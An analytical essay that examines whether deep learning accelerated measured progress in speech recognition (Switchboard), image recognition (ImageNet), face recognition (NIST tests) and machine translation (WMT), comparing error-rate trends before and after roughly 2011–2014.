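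In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), nobody who answered in 2012 or 2013 reported acceleration. Four people who answered between 2014 and 2016 did, and three of them placed it in the previous two to five years, which means it started between about 2011 and 2013. This fits the arrival of deep learning well. But none of the four had answered in 2012, and two other people reported a slowdown in 2014 and 2015, so the pattern may only reflect whom Hanson happened to meet.

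A larger survey asked similar questions in 2016. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) reports that 67 percent of the survey's respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, compared with four of the nine people who answered that question in Hanson's poll. Extrapolating each person's estimated rate of progress gave a median of 36 years to human-level ability, compared with 372 years from Hanson's answers. Much of the gap seems to come from differences in experience. Answers from the eight respondents with at least 20 years in their field implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten implied 24.

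A recent change in pace is hard to detect in a 20-year average. If a field covers 0.4 percent of the distance each year, it covers 8 percent in 20 years. If its pace doubles for the last two of those years, the total rises only to 8.8 percent, too small a difference to detect in guesses this rough. Hanson's separate question about acceleration was a better test, but in 2012 he mostly asked people in areas that deep learning had barely touched.

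### What was there to see in 2013?

Grace's choice of domains had a similar effect. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought that Grace had picked them largely because data were easy to get. Satisfiability, factoring, physics simulation and operations research had long records of speed or problem size, and deep learning played little part in any of them at the time. They are reasonable evidence about how algorithms usually improve, but they could not have revealed a change in image and speech recognition.

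The missing recent years were a bigger problem than the use of raw accuracy. Grace had already warned about the scale, and a logarithmic graph that stopped in 2009 would also have missed deep learning. By the end of 2013, deep learning systems had won the ImageNet contest two years in a row, and researchers had published large gains in recognizing speech from phone calls. Adding those results would probably have revealed a jump in both image and speech recognition. It would not have settled whether the yearly rate of progress had also changed, since one or two results after a jump provide very little evidence about the new rate.

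When AI Impacts reproduced Grace's summary in 2017, it warned that the findings covered nothing since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had generally been greater very recently. It offered no new measurements to show how much faster progress had become.

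## Did speech recognition errors fall faster after 2011?

Errors in transcribing phone calls fell much faster after 2011 than in the years just before, but not clearly faster than in the 1990s. From 1993 to 2017, researchers tested their systems on similar calls, but no single test covers all those years, and some of the apparent progress comes from easier recordings.

Most of the calls come from Switchboard, a collection in which pairs of American strangers discuss an assigned topic for about five minutes. People hesitate, repeat themselves and correct themselves, so these calls are much harder to transcribe than dictation. NIST often added calls from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, and systems did worse on those.

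### What the network replaced

*Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes a typical system of the older kind, which Cambridge University used to win NIST's 2002 evaluation. The system represented the sound as 39 numbers every 10 milliseconds. A dictionary listed the speech sounds in each word. The hidden Markov model had about 6,000 states, because the same speech sound could have different states depending on the sounds next to it. Each state had a mixture of 28 bell curves that scored how well the 39 numbers fitted it. A language model scored how plausible each word was after the previous three, and a search looked for the sequence of words with the best combined score.

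The full system repeated this process several times. It used the early results to adapt to each speaker, then combined the output of six versions of itself. An hour of speech took about 320 hours of processing.

The network that Seide and colleagues presented in 2011 replaced only the bell curves.

### The Switchboard record

The table follows leading systems on Switchboard calls and notes each change in the test or the training data.

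| Date | System | WER | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Dragon | about 78% | first published result, little training speech |
| April 1995 | best entry | 43% | first full evaluation |
| Autumn 1997 | Carnegie Mellon | 35.1% | new collection of calls, Switchboard-2 |
| March 2000 | Cambridge | 32.5% | 1998 test, also Switchboard-2; 265 hours of training speech |
| March 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% | same system on the 2000 test, with calls from the original Switchboard |
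| 2001 | Cambridge | 18.3% | 2000 test now used for development |
| April 2002 | Cambridge | 16.4% | 282 hours of training speech |
| August 2011 | Microsoft | 16.1% | deep network, 309 hours |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | about 2,000 hours |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% | |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | |

The 1993 figure is a poor starting point because that study was mainly about identifying speakers and topics. The 1995 and 1997 scores come from ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, which described progress between those years as slow but considerable.

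The two Cambridge scores from March 2000 come from one system, which had an error rate of 32.5 percent on the Switchboard part of the 1998 test and 19.3 percent on that of the 2000 test. A graph of each year's best score would therefore show a 40 percent improvement that came entirely from different recordings. Hain, Woodland and colleagues suggest in *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* that speakers in the newer calls hesitated less and that the sound was cleaner. From 2000 on, the table uses the same test throughout, but by the time of Cambridge's 2001 and 2002 scores, its engineers were using the calls in that test to develop their system, which weakens the comparison. The 2001 score is from Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002), in *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system*.

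The table also leaves out the best older system, because IBM tested it on different calls. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that IBM's 2004 system had error rates of 16.1 percent on NIST's 2003 test and 15.2 percent on the 2004 test. In 2017 IBM ran its newest system on both tests, and *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Saon, 2017) reports error rates of 8.1 and 7.7 percent. Both systems were trained on about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, so more training speech can't explain the improvement. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows that errors halved in 13 years.

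### How large was the gain in 2011?

Seide and colleagues tested their network on the part of the 2003 test that used calls from Fisher, a newer collection. Its error rate was 18.5 percent, about a third lower than the 27.4 percent of a Gaussian system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues also gives the Seide group's results on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, where the error rate fell by about a third, from 23.6 to 16.1 percent.

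The largest gain in that review was on phone calls. On Google's voice input, a network had an error rate of 12.3 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for the older system, which was trained on far more speech. Error rates fell from 52.3 to 47.6 percent on YouTube videos and from 18.8 to 17.5 percent on broadcast news, a relative reduction of only 7 percent for broadcast news.

The Gaussian systems in the phone-call comparison were also much simpler than the best ones. Each recogniser made a single pass through the recording and did not adapt to the speaker. At the same stage, IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 28.0 percent on the whole 2003 test. Its later passes reduced that to 16.1 percent, which is better than the network's 18.5 percent, even though the network was tested on only the easier calls. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*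 (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) describes a system with an error rate of 17.9 percent on the Fisher calls and 24.9 percent on the rest.

So 2011 is an early date for deep learning's takeover of phone-call recognition. The network beat Cambridge's 2002 score on the 2000 test by about 60 words out of 21,400, but it didn't hold the record on the 2003 test. Sarah Constantin later called 2011 a discontinuity in speech recognition, which is true of single-pass systems but not of the record.

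Engineers then had to find out which of the older refinements still helped. In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) found that correcting for the length of each speaker's vocal tract helped a neural network much less than it had helped Gaussian systems, because the network had largely learned to make the correction itself. Adapting to individual speakers still worked nearly as well as before. Some of the progress after 2011 therefore came from adding back refinements that Gaussian systems already had.

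### Did machines match people?

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports an error rate of 8.0 percent, the first in the table well below any from the Gaussian era. IBM reached 6.6 percent in 2016 and 5.5 percent in March 2017, using the same 2,000 hours of calls. Saon's figures show that most of the improvement came from better acoustic models. Without the final language models, the error rate still fell from 9.3 to 6.7 percent over the two years.

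IBM (2017) compared its newly announced 5.5 percent result with the 6.9 percent it had announced the year before. According to Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate*, IBM's Michael Picheny credited deep learning and faster graphics processors, and said that such improvements used to take many years. That is a fair description of the late 2000s, but IBM's Gaussian system made 21 percent fewer errors in 2004 than the best system of 2003, about the same proportional gain.

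By then Microsoft had claimed that its system matched human transcribers. In *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues gave the 2000 test to professional transcribers, who had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome. Microsoft's system reached the same Switchboard rate in October 2016.

IBM disputed the human figure. It had three people transcribe each call independently and a senior transcriber check their work, and the first pass alone took 12 to 13 hours per hour of speech. IBM measured human error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. Microsoft acknowledged that IBM's procedure was more involved, and Microsoft's system matched the 5.1 percent rate in August 2017.

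On Switchboard, the disputed difference between 5.5 and 5.1 percent is only about 86 words, spread over 40 speakers. The dispute matters more on CallHome, where IBM's best system had a 9.9 percent error rate at the end of 2017. That was better than Microsoft's transcribers but much worse than IBM's. Saon points out that there is no perfect reference transcript to compare people with, and that people don't naturally write down every repetition and false start. The claim of human parity therefore holds for strangers discussing a set topic, but when the speakers know each other, it depends on which transcribers the system is compared with.

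### Three baselines

The next table gives the yearly change in log error for each period, measured in halvings of the error rate, and the equivalent yearly cut in errors. Both figures account for the month of each evaluation.

| Period | Calls | WER | Halvings a year | Yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | Switchboard, different calls | 43 → 19.3% | 0.24 | 15% |
| 1998–2000 | 1998 test | 39.5 → 35.0% | 0.12 | 8% |
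| 2000–2002 | 2000 test | 19.3 → 16.4% | 0.11 | 8% |
| 2003–2004 | 2003 test | 20.4 → 16.1% | 0.23 | 15% |
| 2002–2011 | 2000 test | 16.4 → 16.1% | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| 2011–2017 | 2000 test | 16.1 → 5.1% | 0.28 | 17% |

After 2011, the yearly cut in errors rose from almost nothing during the plateau to 17 percent and stayed there for six years. The yearly cut was about as large between 2015 and 2017 as between 2011 and 2015, so a single jump in 2011 can't easily explain the change.

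Compared with the 1990s, progress after 2011 looks more like a return to an earlier pace. Errors on Switchboard calls fell by about 15 percent a year between 1995 and 2000. Some of that decline came from easier calls, and comparisons on a fixed test give a lower rate. Cambridge cut its errors on the 1998 test by 8 percent a year. On the full 2000 test, Dragon's 1998 system had an error rate of 30.0 percent, compared with 25.4 percent for Cambridge's new system (NIST, 2000), a difference of about 10 percent a year. The true rate for the late 1990s is probably between 8 and 15 percent.

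The comparison with the late 1990s also depends on the scale. Raw error fell more slowly after 2011, by 1.8 percentage points a year compared with 4.8 in the late 1990s, but words per error improved almost four times as fast. Only the speedup relative to the plateau holds on all three scales.

The 17 percent yearly cut is probably too high as well, because it starts from the network's 16.1 percent error rate rather than that of the best 2011 system. IBM's 2017 system had error rates of 5.1 percent on the 2000 test, 8.1 percent on the 2003 test and 7.7 percent on the 2004 test. If the tests differed in difficulty by the same ratio for IBM's 2004 system, its error rate on the 2000 test would have been about 10 percent. Researchers had tuned later systems on the 2000 test, so 12 percent may be closer. If the best error rate in 2011 was 10 to 12 percent, it then fell by only 11 to 13 percent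 a year, and deep networks first set the record some time between 2011 and 2015.

A third baseline is the trend line through Cambridge's scores from 2000 and 2002. Extended to August 2017, it predicts an error rate of about 5 percent, almost exactly what Microsoft achieved. By that standard, deep learning brought the record back to its old trend after a long delay. I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because the line is based on only two scores. If the error rate had fallen by 6 percent a year between them, the prediction would have been 6.6 percent, and at 9 percent a year it would have been 3.7 percent.

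### Harder tests and less money

Harder tests explain some of the apparent slowdown before 2004, which is one objection to using the plateau as a baseline. The winning error rate in NIST's evaluation fell only from 25.4 percent in 2000 to 23.9 percent in 2002, a relative drop of 3 percent a year, because the mix of calls changed to include mobile phones. On the fixed Switchboard calls, the error rate fell 8 percent a year.

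After 2004, NIST no longer tested English phone calls, so that part of the plateau is a gap in the record, not a result of harder tests. A system that beat IBM's 2004 result in 2008, for example, would have had no official evaluation to enter.

Funding is a better explanation. Phone-call recognition advanced quickly from 2002 to 2004 under EARS, a programme with very ambitious targets run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) lists the error rates that teams had to reach on a fixed set of calls whose transcripts they never saw. The 2002 baseline was 27.8 percent, and the target for 2007 was 5.6 percent. The teams beat the first two targets using older methods, with 17.4 percent in 2003 and 13.5 percent in 2004. The 2004 system of Prasad and colleagues also needed less than a twentieth of its predecessor's computing time.

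EARS work on phone calls ended in 2004, three years before its last target was due. DARPA's next large speech programme, GALE, which NIST's *Past HLT Evaluation Projects* dates to 2006–2011, concentrated on Arabic and Mandarin. IBM and BBN, two of the leading EARS participants, joined it. The record for English phone calls stalled just as the funding, the tests and some of the best researchers moved to other work.

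The connection between funding and progress is less clear for the 1990s. DARPA's speech funding also declined late in the decade, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, but errors kept falling by at least 8 percent a year.

The pace of 2004 also probably could not have continued, even with steady funding. EARS had paid for nearly 2,000 hours of new transcribed calls, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this extra data helped about as much as all their algorithmic improvements since 2003. Without it, errors would have fallen by about 8 percent a year, the same rate as in 2000–2002. Another gain that large from data would have required far more speech. Hain and colleagues had already found that tripling the training data from 20 hours removed more than 4 percentage points of error, while tripling it again removed only 1.6.

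Lost funding probably explains a good part of the plateau, so the plateau is a poor guide to what Gaussian systems could have achieved. If they had continued to cut errors by 8 percent a year after 2004, their error rate would have fallen from 16.1 percent on the 2003 test to about 5.5 percent by 2017, compared with the 8.1 percent that deep networks reached. Nobody knows whether they could have kept up that pace, and Woodland called the targets after 2004 "extremely challenging" when the programme was still going well.

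### Why Switchboard no longer measures progress

The record error rate on Switchboard fell only slowly after 2017, from 5.1 to 4.3 percent by 2021. At that level, much of the measured error is noise. People disagree about what was said in unclear passages, and Woodland had proposed in 2004 to score only the words on which two independent transcribers agreed. In 2022, researchers corrected the reference transcripts of the 2000 test and changed the scoring rules, which removed almost half of the best research system's apparent errors and lowered its error rate to 2.3 percent.

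The 2000 test also makes systems look more accurate than they are, because most of its speakers appear in the training data and researchers have tuned their systems on it for years. Between 2015 and the end of 2017, IBM cut its errors by 36 percent on Switchboard, compared with 30 percent on CallHome.

Microsoft's *Human Parity in Speech Recognition* describes the goal as a moving target that now includes meetings, background noise and distant microphones. Error rates now vary far more between kinds of recording than between good systems on the same recording. Canary-Qwen, an open model that NVIDIA released in July 2025, has an error rate of about 1.6 percent on clearly read audiobooks and about 10 percent on recorded meetings.

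## Did image recognition errors fall faster after 2012?

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 9 percent between 2010 and 2011, by 36 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won, and by an average of 33 percent a year over the next five years. The later pace is well documented, but the earlier pace is based on only two contests. Face recognition has a longer record, and progress there was unusually slow in the years just before deep learning.

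### The contest before AlexNet

The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Each system had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories such as "red fox" and "water bottle". Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers tested them on at least 100,000 others. Many photographs show several objects but have only one label, so a system could make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. The top-1 error is the share for which the first guess is wrong.

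NEC Labs and two American universities won the 2010 ImageNet challenge with an error rate of 28.2 percent. According to ImageNet, their system used two hand-designed measurements, SIFT and LBP. SIFT describes the directions of edges around a point, and LBP records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours.

A Xerox laboratory in France won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8 percent, using a method called the Fisher vector. In this method, engineers first fit a mixture of bell curves to local measurements from many photographs, much as speech engineers did with sounds. They then describe each new photograph by how its measurements differ from that mixture. An Oxford team's 2012 entry applied the method separately to edge directions and colour, using 1,024 bell curves for each. The team then passed the resulting 270,000 or so numbers per photograph to a simple classifier.

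### What AlexNet changed

AlexNet took the raw colour values of pixels as input and learned its features from them. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper).

Several choices made a network of this size practical. Each unit passed on its input if that input was positive and output zero otherwise, which made a smaller test network learn six times faster than one with the usual smooth response. At each training step, the team randomly switched off half the units in two of the layers, a technique called dropout, so that no unit could depend on particular others. They also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Depth mattered too, since removing any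 one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points.

People report AlexNet's winning error as either 16.4 or 15.3 percent, and both figures are correct because ImageNet lists two entries from the Toronto team. The first entry used only the supplied photographs and averaged the predictions of five networks, for an error rate of 16.4 percent. The second used extra training data. The team trained two more networks on the whole ImageNet collection, then about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, and fine-tuned them on the contest photographs. Averaging all seven networks gave an error rate of 15.3 percent. A single network trained only on the supplied photographs had an error rate of 18.2 percent.

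The 16.4 percent figure is the right one for a yearly series because the other winners in the series also used only the supplied data. Using 15.3 percent instead would overstate the improvement in 2012 and understate the improvement in 2013, when the winner's error rate was 11.7 percent.

### The winning errors, 2010–2017

The next table gives the best top-5 error in each contest among entries that used only the supplied training data. The 2011, 2013 and 2014 figures come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and the others from the official results.

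| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Cut since previous year | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 0.48 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 43% | 0.82 |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 46% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% | 0.25 |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | 2.3% | 25% | 0.41 |

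The 2014 and 2015 winners each made a larger yearly improvement on log error than AlexNet did in 2012, mostly by finding ways to train much deeper networks. Microsoft's 2015 network had 152 layers, with shortcuts that let information skip some of them.

Whether 2012 looks like a jump or the start of a faster rate depends heavily on the scale.

| Scale | 2010–2011 | 2011–2012 | Yearly average, 2012–2017 |
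|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Log error (halvings) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Reciprocal (photographs per error) | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Measured in percentage points, the error rate fell by nearly the same amount each year before and after 2012, apart from a large drop that year. On a log scale, progress became more than four times as fast and stayed fast. If errors had gone back to falling by 8.5 percent a year after AlexNet, the 2017 winner would have had an error rate of about 10.5 percent, rather than the actual 2.3 percent.

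The size of the jump is harder to estimate on log error because it depends on when the new rate began. If the old rate lasted until the 2012 contest, the jump was about half a halving of the error rate. If the new rate began just after the 2011 contest, it accounts for nearly all of the 2012 gain and leaves almost no jump. No earlier contest entries show how fast deep networks were improving before AlexNet.

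The annual fall in the error rate also slowed after 2015, from 40 percent to 21 percent. Wrong labels probably explain little of this, since the organisers checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found only five labelled wrongly. The trend also does not depend much on teams averaging more networks together. The best single network's error rate fell from 18.2 percent in 2012 to about 4.5 percent in 2015, nearly as fast as that of the winning entries.

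### How good is the one-year baseline?

The contest's organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. They then kept the same categories and test photographs until at least 2014.

The dog breeds probably made the 2012 contest harder. The Xerox team, now working with the French institute INRIA, estimated that better training had improved its results by about 2 percent, yet its error rate rose from 25.8 to 27.1 percent. The table may therefore slightly understate AlexNet's gain.

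Krizhevsky and colleagues avoided this problem by also running AlexNet on the 2010 test. The best error rates on that test were 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.7 percent for a Fisher vector system published in 2011 and 17.0 percent for a single AlexNet network. Errors therefore fell by 9 percent and then by 34 percent, almost the same as in the contest. The University of Amsterdam's 2012 entry also made about 8 percent fewer errors than its 2011 system on the same photographs, so hand-designed systems were still improving when AlexNet overtook them.

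These checks confirm the size of the gain in those two years, but not whether the years were typical. Only four teams entered in 2011, and the 2010 winner wasn't among them. More entrants might have produced a better record. The main conclusion doesn't need an exact baseline, though, because even if log error had really been falling at twice the measured rate before 2012, the rate afterward would still have been more than double that.

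PASCAL VOC provides a longer baseline for object detection. As described earlier, its scores plateaued after 2010, and a convolutional network brought a large gain in 2013. ImageNet added its own detection task in 2013. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the winning score rose from 23 percent that year to 44, 62, 66 and 73 percent over the next four years. Part of the first rise came from more training data, as the 2013 winner's system improved from 22.6 to 26.3 percent when its team simply retrained it on the larger 2014 collection. Even so, object detection scores plateaued, jumped and then rose rapidly for several years.

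### Face recognition

NIST was testing commercial face recognition software long before deep learning. In its identification test, the software takes a photograph of a person and searches a large collection of police photographs for another picture of them. A miss occurs when the person is in the collection but the software fails to return their picture.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) exactly repeated a test from October 2013, with one photograph of each of 1.6 million people. The best software failed to rank the right person first in 4.1 percent of searches in 2013, and in 0.23 percent by June 2018. At least 28 developers had by then beaten the best software of 2013, so the improvement wasn't confined to one company.

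Between 2010 and 2013, by contrast, NEC had reduced its misses by about 30 percent and the other active developers by around 10 percent. The table shows these changes as yearly rates. The strict setting returns a match only above a confidence threshold, which is set so that just one in a thousand searches for people who aren't in the collection produces a false match.

| Measure | Period | Misses | Halvings a year | Yearly cut |
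|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC's software | 2010–2013 | down about 30% | 0.17 | 11% |
| Other developers | 2010–2013 | down about 10% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Right person ranked first | 2013–2018 | 4.1 → 0.23% | 0.89 | 46% |
| Right person in the top 20 | 2013–2018 | 2.9 → 0.15% | 0.92 | 47% |
| Strict setting | 2013–2018 | 9.7 → 1.6% | 0.56 | 32% |

On every measure, misses fell at least three times as fast after 2013 as NEC's had before. Grother and colleagues attribute this to developers replacing their old algorithms with convolutional networks, and call the change a revolution after a period of evolution. NIST receives only compiled programs and can't inspect how they work, so this explanation relies partly on what developers say. But the timing fits the explanation, and the newer software was much better at handling poor photographs, which is what researchers had been training convolutional networks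 to do.

The comparison looks less dramatic over a longer period. NIST's tests of one-to-one matching, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, go back to 1993. When set to accept one in a thousand pairs showing different people, the best systems rejected 79 percent of genuine pairs in 1993, 54 percent in 1997, 20 percent in 2002, 1 percent in 2006 and 0.3 percent in 2010. Over those 17 years, the error rate halved an average of 0.47 times a year, a yearly cut of 28 percent. Between 2002 and 2006, it halved more than once a year, faster than any of the rates after 2013.

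Those older figures overstate how much the software improved, because the photographs changed between tests and better cameras and lighting made some of the later ones easier. One-to-one matching is also a different task from searching a collection of 1.6 million people. For both reasons, 0.47 halvings is not a reliable estimate of the old trend, but the series makes it doubtful that face recognition had always improved as slowly as it did from 2010 to 2013. Likewise, the plateau in speech recognition before 2011 may not represent its earlier rate of progress.

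Two tests five years apart also can't show whether the gain after 2013 came in one jump, but there is some evidence that it didn't. NIST reported in its 2019 update that the best new software was substantially more accurate than anything in the 2018 report, after a few more months of development.

### Do new benchmarks always improve quickly?

One objection to the ImageNet evidence is that researchers tend to make fast progress on any new benchmark, because nobody has yet tried the obvious improvements. The ImageNet contest was only two years old when AlexNet won. On this view, errors might have fallen quickly after 2012 with any method.

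Log error fell most slowly in the first of the seven intervals. If the benchmark's novelty were the main cause of the gains, progress should have been fastest then, when teams had the most obvious improvements left to make. Face recognition is a better test, because the 2013 and 2018 results come from the same photographs and the task was already old. Misses on that task fell faster after convolutional networks arrived, not when the benchmark was new.

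Luck had little effect on the winning scores, even though the contest grew more popular. Teams submitted 35 entries in 2010, 15 in 2011, 123 in 2014 and 172 in 2016, and more entries give the best score more chances to be lucky. But the test set had 100,000 photographs, which keeps the effect of chance small. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* puts the 2014 winner's true error rate between 6.4 and 6.9 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, a range much smaller than the gain of about 5 points over the previous year.

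Popularity could still have mattered by bringing in more people with good ideas. AlexNet attracted many of them, as the 2013 contest had 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Some of the faster progress therefore probably came from extra effort, although deep learning caused much of that effort.

### Did researchers tune their systems to the test?

Thousands of researchers used the same ImageNet photographs for years, so they may have kept methods that happened to work on those photographs. The organisers hid the test labels after 2010 and limited how often teams could submit. In 2015 they found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit was two a week. If 200 equally good systems made their errors independently, picking the best score would lower the measured error by less than 0.2 points.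 A team that used each result to design its next system could gain more.

AlexNet's gain was similar on three tests. It made about 37 percent fewer errors than the best hand-designed entry on the 2012 test and 34 percent fewer on the 2010 test. On a larger collection with 10,184 categories, it made about a third fewer errors than the best published system, with a top-5 error of 40.9 percent compared with 60.9 percent.

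For the networks that followed, the best evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing systems on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old photographs, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and improvements on the old photographs came with slightly larger improvements on the new ones. This is evidence against tuning, because the newest systems should have lost the most accuracy if researchers had gradually adapted their systems to the old photographs.

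The top-1 error rates of three of the systems illustrate the effect on the trend. They were measured on both ImageNet's validation photographs, which researchers can use freely, and the new photographs.

| System | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 64.9% | 75.9% |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% |
| PNASNet (December 2017) | 17.1% | 27.8% |

From AlexNet to PNASNet, the error rate fell by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new ones. On a log scale, however, the improvement was about a quarter smaller on the new photographs, at 1.01 halvings compared with 1.35 on the old ones. The step from Fisher vectors to AlexNet was also about a quarter smaller, at 0.44 halvings compared with 0.58. The ratio between the gain from AlexNet and the gains after it is therefore about the same on both sets of photographs.

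Accuracy was probably lower on the new photographs mostly because they were harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that noise in the selection process had made the photographs harder than Recht and colleagues intended. After correcting for this, they estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The NIST face tests also suggest that progress was not just overfitting to test photographs, since developers never see the photographs NIST uses and their software still improved enormously.

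### ImageNet after the contest

By 2015 the winning systems had passed the best available human score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that a person who had practised on several hundred photographs had a top-5 error rate of 5.1 percent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19 percent for five people who took the same test without such training. Further reductions in top-5 error were becoming small, and researchers increasingly reported top-1 error instead.

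Top-1 error shows a slower but longer-lasting change. On the 2010 test, it fell by 3 percent between the 2010 winner and the 2011 Fisher vector system, then by 18 percent with AlexNet. For single networks on the validation photographs, it fell by about 15 percent a year from AlexNet to PNASNet. The lowest recorded error kept falling at almost the same pace until May 2022, when Google's CoCa reached 91 percent accuracy. The faster pace therefore lasted about ten years on this measure, without the slowdown seen in the contest after 2015. However, CoCa's training data included billions of photographs from outside ImageNet, so the later results come from much more data.

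The record has hardly moved since. Codesota's *ImageNet (ILSVRC)*, a page that tracks published scores, still lists CoCa first, and the site classes the benchmark as saturated. Faults in the test are one likely reason. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes wrong labels, duplicate photographs and overlapping categories. For instance, ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a system can recognize the object and still choose the wrong category.

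Researchers have also moved on to other goals. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, was trained on unlabeled photographs, and a simple classifier trained on its output reached about 88 percent accuracy on ImageNet. That is below CoCa's record, but Meta designed the network to work across many visual tasks without retraining it for each one. So the flat ImageNet record since 2022 is poor evidence that image recognition has stopped improving.

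## Did machine translation improve faster after 2014?

Neural networks clearly improved machine translation between 2014 and 2016, at least for languages with plenty of training text. The yearly rate of progress probably rose for translation from English into German, but the scores for English into French show no speedup.

### From phrases to networks

A phrase-based system combines several separately trained models. One scores phrase translations, another scores changes in word order, and a third is a language model like those used in speech recognition. The system searches for the translation with the highest weighted sum of these scores. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) points out that phrase-based systems generalise less well than neural ones because they store words and phrases as plain strings, while neural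 systems use word vectors.

A neural encoder-decoder learns the whole translation task at once. The encoder turns a sentence into one list of numbers per word, or per piece of a rare word, and the decoder writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each step, attention scores the relevance of every source piece, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the encoder's lists. The decoder chooses the next piece based on this average and what it has already written. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers.

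### Why scores from different years mislead

The main public record of progress comes from the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which systems translate news stories. The organisers choose new stories every year, so a higher winning score can mean a better system or easier text.

*Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) measured how much the difficulty of the texts had changed. A single newer system translated both the 2007 and the 2012 texts in seven language directions. Its average BLEU score was 41.5 on the 2007 texts and 30.0 on the 2012 texts. The drop varied between languages. The score fell from 51.2 to 38.3 for Spanish into English and from 52.3 to 25.0 for Czech into English.

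Differences like these undermine Sarah Constantin's 2017 comparison of the top BLEU scores in NIST's translation evaluations. Between 2008 and 2012, the best score for Arabic into English fell from 48 to about 40, and the best score for Chinese into English rose from 30 to about 32. Constantin concluded that translation hadn't improved at all. But the two evaluations used different texts, and Graham and colleagues found a fall of more than 8 points for a system that hadn't changed.

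Both evaluations also took place before neural systems entered the field, so they can't show how neural networks affected the trend. Constantin thought it unclear whether neural networks raised BLEU scores at all, and quoted the 2016 scores of Google's neural system, 40.4 for English into French and 26.3 for English into German. The same Google paper lists lower scores for phrase-based systems on the same texts, 37.0 and 20.7.

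### What BLEU misses

BLEU is a poor way to compare different kinds of system, even when they translate the same texts. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) report in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* that programs built from hand-written grammar rules get much lower BLEU scores than statistical systems that people rate equally highly. In the 2016 contest, human judges ranked one of these rule-based programs first for English into Russian, ahead of every neural and phrase-based entry.

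BLEU scores also understated the quality of some neural systems. In Romanian-to-English translation, the best neural system scored 34.1 and the best phrase-based system scored 35.4, but human judges preferred the neural system.

Google ran into the opposite problem when it trained its English–French system further, directly on a measure much like BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Before this extra training, the system already scored higher on BLEU than the phrase-based system, which had 37.0, and people rated its translations much higher (4.46 against 3.87). The raters saw only 500 sentences, so they could have missed a small improvement from the extra training.

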